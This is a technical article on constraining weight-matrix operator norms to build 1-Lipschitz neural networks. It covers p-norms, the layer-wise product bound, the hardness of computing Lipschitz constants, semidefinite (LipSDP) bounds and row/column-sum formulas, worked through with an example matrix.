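# Operator-norm constraints on weight matrices for building 1-Lipschitz neural networks

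## Lipschitz constants, vector norms and operator norms

A function is 1-Lipschitz, or non-expansive, if any two outputs are no further apart than the corresponding inputs. Neural networks do not have this property by default. A small, well-chosen change to an image, called an adversarial perturbation, can make a trained classifier switch from a right answer to a wrong one because the network amplifies the change. The usual remedy is to prevent every weight matrix from lengthening any vector, and to choose nonlinear steps between the matrices that do not stretch distances either. A matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, so every weight matrix must have an operator norm of at most one.

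The best-known reason for such a limit is protection against adversarial perturbations. If a classifier's scores cannot move further than its input does, one can calculate how large a perturbation must be to change the decision. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) also points to Wasserstein GANs, in which an image generator trains against a second network, the critic. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images, which is roughly the least average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. By a classical duality theorem, this distance equals the largest difference in average output that a 1-Lipschitz function can produce between the two distributions, so a critic that exceeds the limit estimates something else. Such limits are also used in plug-and-play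 algorithms, which reconstruct an image by alternating between fitting the measurements and running a denoiser. Their convergence proofs need a bound on how far the denoiser can stretch distances, because errors may otherwise grow from one round to the next.

A Lipschitz bound can also be used to build a monotonic model, whose score never falls when one of the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_d$ rises. If a network $g$ is 1-Lipschitz with respect to the sum of absolute changes in its inputs, then raising a single input by $t$ lowers $g$ by at most $t$. The same change raises $x_1 + \dots + x_d$ by $t$, so $g(x) + x_1 + \dots + x_d$ cannot fall.

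### Networks and lengths

A feed-forward network alternates affine layers with activation functions. With $K$ layers it computes

$$\Phi(x) = A_K(\sigma(A_{K-1}(\cdots \sigma(A_1(x)) \cdots))), \qquad A_k(x) = W_k x + b_k,$$

where $W_k$ is a weight matrix, $b_k$ is a vector of constants called the bias, and $\sigma$ is the activation. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces every negative coordinate by zero and leaves the others alone. A two-layer network, in this way of counting, has two affine layers with one activation between them.

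"Further apart" has no meaning until someone fixes a measure of length. The p-norms are the standard family. For $1 \le p < \infty$,

$$\|x\|_p = \left(|x_1|^p + \dots + |x_d|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

and $\|x\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry. The vector $(3, -4)$ has length 7 in the 1-norm, 5 in the 2-norm (ordinary Euclidean length) and 4 in the ∞-norm.

In two dimensions, the unit ball, the set of all vectors of length at most one, has a different shape for each $p$. For $p = 1$ it is a square with corners at $(\pm 1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 1)$, for $p = 2$ it is a disc, and for $p = \infty$ it is a square with corners at $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. As $p$ increases from 1, the ball expands from the first square to the disc, then approaches the second square as $p \to \infty$.

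The choice of norm matters a great deal in high dimensions. If every pixel in a 10,000-pixel image changes by 0.01, the total change has length 0.01 in the ∞-norm, 1 in the 2-norm and 100 in the 1-norm. A guarantee against perturbations of size up to 0.5 therefore covers this change if size is measured in the ∞-norm, but not if it is measured in the 2-norm or the 1-norm.

Each $p$ has a partner, the dual exponent $p^{\ast}$, which satisfies $1/p + 1/p^{\ast} = 1$. With $1/\infty$ read as zero, 1 pairs with ∞, and 2 pairs with itself. The pairing comes from Hölder's inequality: for any two vectors $a$ and $x$ of the same dimension,

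$$|a_1 x_1 + \dots + a_d x_d| \le \|a\|_{p^{\ast}} \, \|x\|_p.$$

The inequality is tight because for every $a$, some nonzero $x$ gives equality. So $\|a\|_{p^{\ast}}$ is the largest value that the weighted sum can reach on the unit ball of the p-norm. A unit that computes $x_1 - 2x_2$, for example, has $a = (1, -2)$. On the upright square, its largest value is 3, the 1-norm of $a$, reached at $(1, -1)$. On the tilted square, its largest value is 2, the ∞-norm of $a$, reached at $(0, -1)$. On the disc, it is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, the 2-norm of $a$, reached in the direction of $a$. When a unit's inputs are measured in the p-norm, its weights must therefore be measured in the $p^{\ast}$-norm.

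### The stretch of an affine layer

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest $K$ such that

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\|_q \le K \, \|x - y\|_p \quad \text{for all inputs } x, y.$$

The function is 1-Lipschitz if $K \le 1$. Usually $q = p$, but the two norms can differ. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, call the version with two different norms non-standard in mathematics but useful for certifying robustness. However, it is just a case of the ordinary definition for maps between metric spaces, with the metrics given by the two norms. On the real line, $|x|$ has Lipschitz constant 1, while $x^2$ has no Lipschitz constant because its slope is unbounded.

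The operator norm of a matrix is its maximum stretch:

$$\|W\|_{p \to q} = \max_{\|x\|_p = 1} \|Wx\|_q,$$

with $\|W\|_p$ as shorthand for $\|W\|_{p \to p}$. An affine layer $f(x) = Wx + b$ has exactly this number as its Lipschitz constant, and the proof takes three lines. Subtracting two outputs gives $f(x) - f(y) = W(x - y)$, so the bias cancels. Any vector $v$ can occur as the difference $x - y$, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest value of $\|Wv\|_q / \|v\|_p$ over all nonzero $v$. Multiplying $v$ by a number multiplies top and bottom alike, so it is enough to look at vectors of length one, which is the definition above. A bias moves every output by the same amount and leaves the distances between them as they were, so it needs no constraint at all.

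The running example from here on is the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1 - 2x_2,\; 3x_1)$. The table gives its stretch, output length divided by input length, for three inputs.

| Input x | Output Wx | Stretch, 1-norm | Stretch, 2-norm | Stretch, ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 3) | 4 | 3.16 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
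| (1, 1) | (−1, 3) | 2 | 2.24 | 3 |

The stretch depends on the input's direction, as expected for any matrix that is not a multiple of a rotation. It also depends on the norm, and changing the norm does not rescale every stretch by the same factor. In the 1-norm, the matrix stretches $(1, 1)$ no more than $(0, 1)$, while in the ∞-norm it stretches $(1, 1)$ as much as $(1, 0)$.

Each operator norm is a maximum over all inputs, not just these three, so we find it from the image of the whole unit ball. $W$ maps the tilted unit square of the 1-norm to a parallelogram with corners $\pm(1, 3)$ and $\pm(2, 0)$. In any norm, no point of a parallelogram is further from the origin than its furthest corner, so $\|W\|_1 = 4$. Similarly, $W$ maps the corners of the upright unit square of the ∞-norm to $\pm(-1, 3)$ and $\pm(3, 3)$, so $\|W\|_\infty = 3$. It maps the unit disc of the 2-norm to an ellipse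 whose longest radius is $\|W\|_2$, about 3.26, which is slightly more than any entry in the 2-norm column. For larger matrices, simple formulas in the rows, columns and singular values replace these pictures. The answer changes again if we measure inputs and outputs in different norms. For example, $(1, -1)$ has length 1 in the ∞-norm and its image $(3, 3)$ has length 6 in the 1-norm, so $\|W\|_{\infty \to 1}$ is at least 6.

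Some matrix norms do not measure how much a matrix can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm is the Euclidean length of the list of all the matrix's entries, here $\sqrt{1 + 4 + 9 + 0} \approx 3.74$. If the matrix has more than one row, the Frobenius norm is not the operator norm for any vector norm used for both input and output. Every such operator norm of the identity matrix is 1, because the identity leaves every vector unchanged, but the Frobenius norm of the $n \times n$ identity is $\sqrt{n}$.

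The Frobenius norm is never smaller than $\|W\|_2$, so dividing $W$ by it makes the map 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, but usually shrinks $W$ more than necessary. This guarantee can fail in other norms. Dividing the example matrix by its Frobenius norm gives a matrix that still stretches the input $(1, 0)$ by a factor of about 1.07 in the 1-norm. Some authors write $\|W\|_p$ for the p-norm of the list of entries, but here it always means the maximum factor by which $W$ stretches a vector in the p-norm.

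### The constant of a whole network

One could train a network without restrictions and then compute its Lipschitz constant. A ReLU network with a single output is piecewise affine. In each region of inputs where the same hidden units are active, the output is an affine function with some slope vector $a$, and by Hölder's inequality its Lipschitz constant there is $\|a\|_{p^{\ast}}$. A straight path between two inputs may cross several regions, but the output never changes faster along it than it can in the steepest region. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is therefore the largest $\|a\|_{p^{\ast}}$ over all regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an elementary proof of this well-known fact.

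A network that has the example matrix in its first layer and adds up the two hidden units computes $f(x) = \max(0, x_1 - 2x_2) + \max(0, 3x_1)$. This function is linear on each of four regions of the plane, with gradients $(0, 0)$, $(1, -2)$, $(3, 0)$ and, where both units are active, $(4, -2)$. The last gradient is the steepest and gives $f$ a Lipschitz constant of 4 for $p = 1$, $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$ for $p = 2$ and 6 for $p = \infty$.

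Two hidden units make four regions. A hundred hidden units, on inputs of a hundred dimensions or more, can make $2^{100}$.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact constant in the 2-norm is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no polynomial-time algorithm can replace this enumeration unless P = NP. Their proof uses the minimisation of a concave quadratic function over a hypercube. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and each corner of the hypercube represents one on-off pattern. Computing the constant means maximising the squared length of the slope, which is a quadratic function of this pattern.

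Froese and colleagues extended the result to every p-norm by a different route. They start from a graph whose vertices are coloured with $k$ colours and ask whether it contains $k$ vertices, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another. From the graph they build a two-layer network whose Lipschitz constant is at least $8T^2$ if such vertices exist and at most $8T^2 - 8$ if they do not, where $T = k + k(k-1)/2$. A fast method for computing the constant would therefore also solve the graph problem quickly. The network has only $k + 1$ inputs, so a low input dimension $d$ does not make the constant easy to compute. Froese and colleagues also show that, under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability, the exponent in the running time for a fixed number of layers must grow in proportion to $d$, much as it does when enumerating the regions.

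Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that in the 1-norm and the ∞-norm it is hard to get within a factor that grows almost linearly with the input dimension. For three-layer networks, no approximation factor is achievable in polynomial time unless P = NP. This follows from adding a ReLU to the output of a two-layer network without biases for which it is hard to decide whether the output is ever positive. If the output is never positive, the new network is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is zero. Otherwise, the constant is positive. An estimate within any factor of the true constant would distinguish these two cases and so solve the original decision problem.

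*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of deep networks to within a factor below 22/21, even when the networks have a single input.

Restricting the network to convex functions, by allowing only nonnegative weights after the first layer, makes the exact Lipschitz constant easier to compute for some norms. With input dimension $d$, the constant for $p = 1$ can be found by solving $2d$ linear programs, which takes polynomial time. For $p = \infty$ it requires $2^d$ linear programs, which is manageable when $d$ is small. But *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves that deciding whether the Euclidean constant of a two-layer convex network reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. *Parameterized Complexity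 of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for every rational $p$ strictly between 1 and ∞, the problem remains hard even when the input dimension is small.

These theorems concern the worst case, and researchers have computed exact constants for small networks. Scaman and Virmaux used a grid search for inputs of up to about five dimensions, and Jordan and Dimakis gave an exact algorithm alongside their hardness result. But computing the constant after training is too late for most of the uses above, since nothing in ordinary training keeps it near one. The constant of a single affine layer is much easier to work with. It is one operator norm, which is easy to compute for $p = 1$, 2 and ∞, and a designer can keep it at or below one throughout training. If every layer meets that limit and every activation is 1-Lipschitz, the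 whole network is 1-Lipschitz by construction, with no need to search its regions.

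## Why limiting every layer limits the whole network

Suppose that $f$ has Lipschitz constant at most $L_f$, and that $g$, which takes the output of $f$ as its input, has Lipschitz constant at most $L_g$. Then for any two inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$\|g(f(x)) - g(f(y))\| \le L_g \, \|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L_g L_f \, \|x - y\|.$$

The first step applies the bound on $g$ to the points $f(x)$ and $f(y)$, and the second applies the bound on $f$. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) uses the same proof as a first step towards bounding the sensitivity of transformers.

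A network is a longer chain of this kind. Take two inputs at distance $\delta$ in the p-norm. After the first affine layer they are at most $\|W_1\|_p \, \delta$ apart. A 1-Lipschitz activation cannot increase that distance, and the second affine layer multiplies it by at most $\|W_2\|_p$. Continuing to the last layer gives the product bound:

$$\mathrm{Lip}_p(\Phi) \le \|W_K\|_p \cdots \|W_2\|_p \, \|W_1\|_p.$$

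If $\|W_k\|_p \le 1$ for every $k$, the product of these norms is at most one, so the network is 1-Lipschitz. Neumayer and colleagues call matrices that meet this condition p-norm-constrained weights. The limit of one loses no generality. As *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) points out, multiplying the output of a 1-Lipschitz network by $K$ makes it $K$-Lipschitz.

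The activation has to be 1-Lipschitz in the same norm as the layers around it. For a component-wise activation $s$, it is enough that $|s(a) - s(b)| \le |a - b|$ for all numbers $a$ and $b$. Then no coordinate of the difference between two vectors grows in absolute value, so no p-norm of the difference grows. ReLU, tanh and the absolute value meet this condition. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, has slopes up to about 1.13, so it must be divided by that number to meet it. GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups of units, is not component-wise, but it is 1-Lipschitz in every p-norm.

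Activations that return more numbers than they receive need a separate check for each norm. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace each coordinate $t$ with the pair $(\cos t, \sin t)$. The derivative of this pair always has Euclidean length one, but its 1-norm can reach $\sqrt{2}$, so the activation is 1-Lipschitz for $p = 2$ but not for $p = 1$. For networks in the 1-norm and the ∞-norm, *Incremental stability in $p=1$ and $p=\infty$* (2026) uses activations whose Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, has a p-norm of exactly one almost everywhere.

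### Matching the norms between layers

The proof never needed the same norm throughout. It needed only that the middle distance, $\|f(x) - f(y)\|$, mean the same thing as an output of $f$ and as an input of $g$. A designer can therefore pick a sequence of exponents $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_K$ and require

$$\|W_k\|_{p_{k-1} \to p_k} \le 1 \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K,$$

with the activation after layer $k$ 1-Lipschitz in the $p_k$-norm. The network is then 1-Lipschitz from the $p_0$-norm to the $p_K$-norm.

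The guarantee fails if the norm used for one layer's output differs from the norm used for the next layer's input. Let the first layer send a number $x$ to $(x, x, x, x)$. Its largest output entry is $|x|$, so its norm into the ∞-norm is 1. Let the second layer be the row $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, whose spectral norm is its Euclidean length, $\sqrt{4 \cdot \tfrac14} = 1$. Both layers have norm 1, but together they compute $2x$. This happens because the vector $(1,1,1,1)$ has length 1 in the ∞-norm, used for the first layer's output, but length 2 in the 2-norm, used for the second layer's input. With $n$ copies and a row of entries $1/\sqrt{n}$, the factor is $\sqrt{n}$, so the error grows with width. It also compounds with depth, so ten such pairs of four-unit layers in sequence multiply their input by 1,024.

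Constraining both layers in the same norm, either the ∞-norm or the 2-norm, makes the network 1-Lipschitz. With the ∞-norm, the second layer's row must shrink to $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. With the 2-norm, the row can stay as it is, but the first layer must send $x$ to $(\tfrac{x}{2}, \tfrac{x}{2}, \tfrac{x}{2}, \tfrac{x}{2})$. In both cases the network computes $x$.

A network with a single output has a useful freedom here. On the real line every p-norm is just the absolute value, so the exponent at the end of the chain makes no difference, and the hidden layers can use any $q$ they like. Neumayer and colleagues state the resulting condition as

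$$\|W_1\|_{p \to q} \le 1, \qquad \|W_k\|_q \le 1 \quad \text{for } k = 2, \dots, K.$$

Only the first layer's constraint depends on the norm of the input. With $q = \infty$, for instance, Hölder's inequality shows that the weights of each unit in that layer must have a $p^{\ast}$-norm of at most one. Anil and colleagues use this arrangement to prove that GroupSort networks can approximate every single-output 1-Lipschitz function.

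A classifier with several scores keeps some of this freedom. If the last exponent is ∞, no single score can change by more than the input does in the p-norm. This is enough to bound how quickly the gap between the highest score and the others can shrink.

The choice of $q$ also changes the product bound. The earlier two-unit network $f(x) = \max(0, x_1 - 2x_2) + \max(0, 3x_1)$ has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$. Measuring its hidden layer in the ∞-norm gives a bound of $3 \times 2 = 6$, the 2-norm gives $3.26 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.61$, and the 1-norm gives $\sqrt{20} \times 1$, which is exact. The 1-norm is not always best, however. If the hidden layer copies its two inputs and the output layer returns only the first, the ∞-norm gives the exact constant, 1, while the 1-norm gives $\sqrt{2}$.

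### How loose the product can be

The product bound is close to the true Lipschitz constant for a network this small, but in other cases it can be arbitrarily far off. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$ keeps the first coordinate and deletes the second, while $\mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$ keeps the second and deletes the first. Each has norm one in every p-norm, so the product bound for one followed by the other is one. But the second matrix deletes the only coordinate the first keeps, so the true constant is zero. The norm of a product of two matrices equals the product of their norms only if the matrix applied first maps a direction it stretches most to a direction the other stretches most.

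Activations can cause the same gap between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant. Kuang and colleagues give the example of a unit that computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ and feeds a second unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. The product bound is $10^6$, but $y$ is never negative, so the second unit always returns zero and the true constant is again zero.

Biases also affect a network's Lipschitz constant, although they don't affect the constant of any single layer. Consider one input that feeds 100 ReLU units with weight 1, and an output that adds 50 of them and subtracts the other 50. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. If all the biases are equal, the units cancel and the function is constant. If all 50 added units activate before any of the subtracted ones, the slope reaches 50. Kuang and colleagues prove more generally that, with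 the weights fixed, changing the biases alone can move the true Lipschitz constant between zero and a value proportional to the number of hidden units.

Two networks that compute the same function can have very different product bounds. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the function unchanged. Rescaling a single unit this way can usually make the product bound arbitrarily large.

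In ordinary networks, the product bound is often far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Kuang and colleagues collect reports of bounds that are too large by factors from about $10^2$ to more than $10^20$. In a norm-constrained network, the guarantee holds even if the bound is loose, because the true constant can't exceed the product, which is at most one. But a loose bound does limit what the network can express. If successive layers don't align, the function may be much flatter than the limit allows, and a Wasserstein critic that is too flat underestimates the distance.

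Choosing layers that shrink vectors as little as possible reduces the waste. Kuang and colleagues prove this in a simplified setting, a stack of square matrices without activations that together compute the identity. The product of the matrices' spectral norms equals the network's true Lipschitz constant, which is one, exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally. The researchers infer that penalizing the product during training should bring it closer to the true constant, because a large network can usually compute nearly the same function in many ways.

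### Sharper bounds from semidefinite programming

The other response is to analyse all the layers together. The product bound uses only one fact about the activation, that it does not stretch differences. ReLU, tanh and sigmoid also never decrease, so their slopes lie between 0 and 1. Kuang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of using this with a difference of two units, such as $\sigma(3x) - \sigma(2x)$. Its slope can reach 5 if the slopes of $\sigma$ can be anything from −1 to 1, but cannot exceed 3 if they lie between 0 and 1.

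LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds this fact into a bound for the 2-norm. Take a network with one hidden layer and two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. The hidden units then differ by $\Delta v = W_1 \Delta x$ before the activation and by some $\Delta h$ after it, and the outputs differ by $\Delta y = W_2 \Delta h$. Because the slopes lie between 0 and 1, each $\Delta h_i$ lies between 0 and $\Delta v_i$, which means that $\Delta h_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta h_i) \ge 0$. The method looks for a number $\gamma$ and nonnegative multipliers $\lambda_i$ such that, for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$,

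$$\gamma \|\Delta x\|_2^2 - \|\Delta y\|_2^2 \;\ge\; 2 \sum_i \lambda_i \, \Delta h_i (\Delta v_i - \Delta h_i).$$

For any change that the network can really produce, the right-hand side is nonnegative, so $\|\Delta y\|_2 \le \sqrt{\gamma}\, \|\Delta x\|_2$. Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic expression in $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$, which is nonnegative everywhere exactly when the matrix

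$$\begin{pmatrix} \gamma I & -W_1^{\top} \Lambda \\ -\Lambda W_1 & 2\Lambda - W_2^{\top} W_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

has no negative eigenvalue, where $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of the $\lambda_i$. Finding the smallest such $\gamma$ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve in polynomial time. In the two-unit example, $\lambda_1 = 5/2$, $\lambda_2 = 5/3$ and $\gamma = 20$ satisfy the condition, so the method finds the exact constant, $\sqrt{20}$, where the product of spectral norms gave 4.61.

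For deeper networks, the matrix gains a block for every layer. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, note that the product of spectral norms corresponds to one permitted choice of $\gamma$ and the multipliers, so the optimal bound is never looser than that product.

The LipSDP bound can still be far from the true constant, because its condition does not involve the biases. In the network of 100 units that add and subtract, the bound must hold for every choice of bias, so it cannot fall below 50 even when the true constant is zero. The original method also requires component-wise activations. Pauli, Havens and colleagues extended it to GroupSort in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024), using the fact that sorting a group leaves its sum unchanged.

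The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit in the network. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) tested the standard method on networks of 30 to 70 layers with 60 to 120 units per layer, and it did not finish within an hour. To get a result, they had to split the networks into ten-layer pieces and multiply the pieces' bounds, which reintroduces the product bound at every split.

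Their method replaces the large program with a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so the running time grows in proportion to depth. It also takes advantage of restricting the inputs to a small ball. For a random network of 30 layers, the product bound was about $3 \times 10^{10}$, while the gradient at the centre of the ball had a norm of 0.0015. The certified bound came close to that norm once the ball was small enough. Such a local bound can help certify one image, but a critic or a denoiser needs a bound that holds for all inputs.

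Syed and Hu choose the multipliers with explicit formulas, which avoids solving semidefinite programs. On a three-layer network with 100 units per layer, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, their best formula gave an upper bound of 17.32 on the Lipschitz constant, compared with 18.79 for the best earlier method of this type.

Much of the gain may be available with even less computation. On another small MNIST network, Kuang and colleagues found a product bound of 26.78, while a layer-by-layer semidefinite method gave 17.88 in nearly five minutes. They achieved more than half of that improvement in half a minute by rescaling the hidden units without changing the network's function, which lowered the product bound itself to 21.94.

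When a neural network controls a physical system, a single Lipschitz constant leaves out information about how the network and the system interact. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) keep some of that information in a condition whose size depends only on the system and the widths of the network's last two layers, so it doesn't grow with the network's depth.

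A semidefinite bound is harder to use during training than to compute afterwards, because during training the weights and the multipliers are both unknown and the problem is no longer convex. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) changes variables to make the condition convex again. On MNIST, this gave a certified constant of 9.8 with 97.1% accuracy, against 140.6 and 96.5% for unconstrained training. However, the time for the semidefinite step grows with the cube of the number of hidden units, and the version for large networks goes back to the product of spectral norms.

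Kuang and colleagues compared training on the product bound directly with four methods based on semidefinite conditions. They trained MNIST classifiers under ten limits on the Lipschitz constant, from 10 to 100. With ReLU at the strictest limit, the product bound gave more than seven times the training loss of Sandwich, a layer design derived from LipSDP. With the cosine and sine activation, the product bound gave the lowest loss at seven of the ten limits, and one of the semidefinite designs had the lowest at the three strictest. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit, so the differences had little practical effect on classification. They were larger for autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it. The autoencoders had to be 1-Lipschitz in a norm learned during training. The cosine and sine network had 12–24% less training error than principal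 component analysis (PCA), the best affine method, while the other Lipschitz networks did no better than PCA.

These results favour the simple per-layer limit if the activation uses nearly all of the permitted slope. The limit also works in any p-norm, whereas LipSDP and most of its successors cover only the 2-norm.

### Choosing the norm

The norm on the input should measure the kind of change we want to guard against. If every pixel or sensor reading may be off by a small amount, the ∞-norm is the natural choice, since it bounds each coordinate separately and lets them all change at once. The 1-norm measures the total amount of change, whether an attacker concentrates it in a few coordinates or spreads it over many. The 2-norm suits ordinary distance and signal energy, and Xu and Sivaranjani describe it as standard in signal processing and control. Sometimes the application determines the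 norm. A Wasserstein critic must use the norm that defines the distance between images, and the construction of monotonic models needs the 1-norm.

A bound in one norm always implies some bound in another. For a vector with $d$ entries and exponents $p \le r$,

$$\|x\|_r \le \|x\|_p \le d^{\,1/p - 1/r} \, \|x\|_r.$$

The left inequality is an equality when the vector has one nonzero entry, and the right inequality is an equality when all entries have the same absolute value. For a network with $d$ inputs and a single output, this gives the following constants.

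| 1-Lipschitz in the | Constant in the 1-norm | Constant in the 2-norm | Constant in the ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 1 | at most √d | at most d |
| 2-norm | at most 1 | 1 | at most √d |
| ∞-norm | at most 1 | at most 1 | 1 |

A function that is 1-Lipschitz in the 1-norm can have a Lipschitz constant as large as $\sqrt{d}$ in the 2-norm and $d$ in the $\infty$-norm. The sum $x_1 + \dots + x_d$ reaches both. For an image of 10,000 pixels, these constants are 100 and 10,000.

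The ∞-norm in the last row also gives the other two guarantees, but it is the most restrictive choice. Wherever the function is differentiable, the absolute values of its gradient entries must sum to at most one. A function that weights all 10,000 pixels equally can then have a Euclidean slope of at most 0.01, a hundredth of what the 2-norm limit permits. Most of that restriction is unnecessary if the threat is a Euclidean perturbation.

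With several outputs, the output norm changes too, so even the ∞-norm guarantee no longer always carries over to other norms with the same constant. For example, the map from $x$ to $(x, x, x, x)$ has Lipschitz constant 1 in the ∞-norm and 2 in the 2-norm. In general, moving from exponent $p$ to a larger exponent $r$ can multiply the constant by up to $n^{1/p - 1/r}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. Moving to a smaller exponent $r$ can multiply it by up to $m^{1/r - 1/p}$, where $m$ is the number of outputs.

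It is best to convert a Lipschitz bound from one norm to another once, for the whole network, because converting layer by layer multiplies the bound by the conversion factor at every layer. With ten layers of 100 units, going from the 2-norm to the ∞-norm layer by layer multiplies the bound by 10 each time, or $10^{10}$ in all, while a single conversion at the network's input and output multiplies it by 10.

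A designer who needs protection in several norms can instead impose two limits on every matrix, $\|W_k\|_1 \le 1$ and $\|W_k\|_\infty \le 1$. By the Riesz–Thorin interpolation theorem, $\|W_k\|_p \le 1$ for every $p$ between 1 and $\infty$, so with component-wise 1-Lipschitz activations the network is 1-Lipschitz in every p-norm.

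## Computing the norm of a weight matrix from its rows, columns and singular values

An operator norm is a maximum over infinitely many input vectors. For $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$, one of a few inputs known in advance always attains the maximum, so each norm is the largest of a short list of sums. For $p = 2$, computing the norm takes an iterative calculation. For almost every other exponent, no efficient exact method exists unless P = NP.

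### Column sums and row sums

Multiplying $W$ by $x$ adds up the columns of $W$, each weighted by one entry of $x$. If the columns are $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|Wx\|_1 = \|x_1 w_1 + \dots + x_n w_n\|_1 \le |x_1| \, \|w_1\|_1 + \dots + |x_n| \, \|w_n\|_1 \le \max_j \|w_j\|_1 \cdot \|x\|_1.$$

An input with a one in the position of the column whose absolute values have the largest sum, and zeros elsewhere, reaches this bound. So $\|W\|_1$ equals that sum.

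A column holds the weights from one input to all the units of the layer. The sum of their absolute values is the total change in the outputs, before the activation, when that input alone changes by one. An adversary who can change the inputs by a fixed total amount therefore changes these outputs most by altering only the input whose column has the largest sum.

Row $i$ of $W$ holds the weights that output $i$ applies to the inputs. If each input can change by up to one, the output $w_{i1} x_1 + \dots + w_{in} x_n$ can change by at most $|w_{i1}| + \dots + |w_{in}|$. An adversary achieves this maximum by moving each input up by one if its weight is positive and down by one if it is negative. The ∞-norm of the output change is the largest change in any single output, so $\|W\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

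The example matrix has columns $(1, 3)$ and $(-2, 0)$, whose absolute values sum to 4 and 2, and rows $(1, -2)$ and $(3, 0)$, whose absolute values both sum to 3. So $\|W\|_1 = 4$ and $\|W\|_\infty = 3$, as the parallelograms showed. *What Is a Matrix Norm?* (2021) suggests remembering which is which by the shape of the symbols, since 1 is vertical, like a column, and ∞ is horizontal, like a row. Some software libraries store the weights with one row per input, which swaps the two formulas.

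The 1-norm and ∞-norm of a weight matrix are quick to compute. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) note in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that the time needed grows in proportion to the number of weights. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, computing either one takes about a million additions.

### Different norms for input and output

The argument for columns never used the 1-norm on the output side, only the triangle inequality, which every norm satisfies. The argument for rows is Hölder's inequality for one particular exponent. Both therefore generalise at once:

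$$\|W\|_{1 \to q} = \text{largest column } q\text{-norm}, \qquad \|W\|_{p \to \infty} = \text{largest row } p^{\ast}\text{-norm}.$$

Guth, Maldague and Urschel (2023), in *Estimating the matrix p → q norm*, give the input that reaches the second maximum. Its entries are $\mathrm{sign}(r_j)\,|r_j|^{p^{\ast}-1}$, where $r$ is the row with the largest $p^{\ast}$-norm. For $p = 2$, this input is the row itself. Both formulas apply to $\|W\|_{1 \to \infty}$, which is the largest absolute entry of the matrix, here 3.

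The reverse combination, $\|W\|_{\infty \to 1}$, is much harder to compute. The inputs with ∞-norm at most one fill a cube, and any point of a cube is a weighted average of its corners. The output at that point is the same weighted average of the corners' outputs, so its 1-norm can't exceed the largest of theirs. It is therefore enough to test the corners, where every entry is $+1$ or $-1$. Opposite corners give outputs with equal 1-norms, which leaves two to test in the example. The input $(1, 1)$ gives $(-1, 3)$, with 1-norm 4, so the 6 found earlier at $(1, -1)$ is the maximum, and $\|W\|_{\infty \to 1} = 6$. With 100 input entries, there would be $2^{99}$ corners to test, about $6 \times 10^{29}$.

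The table gives all nine norms of the example matrix for exponents 1, 2 and ∞.

| Input norm | Output 1-norm | Output 2-norm | Output ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 4 | 3.162 | 3 |
| 2-norm | 4.472 | 3.257 | 3 |
| ∞-norm | 6 | 4.243 | 3 |

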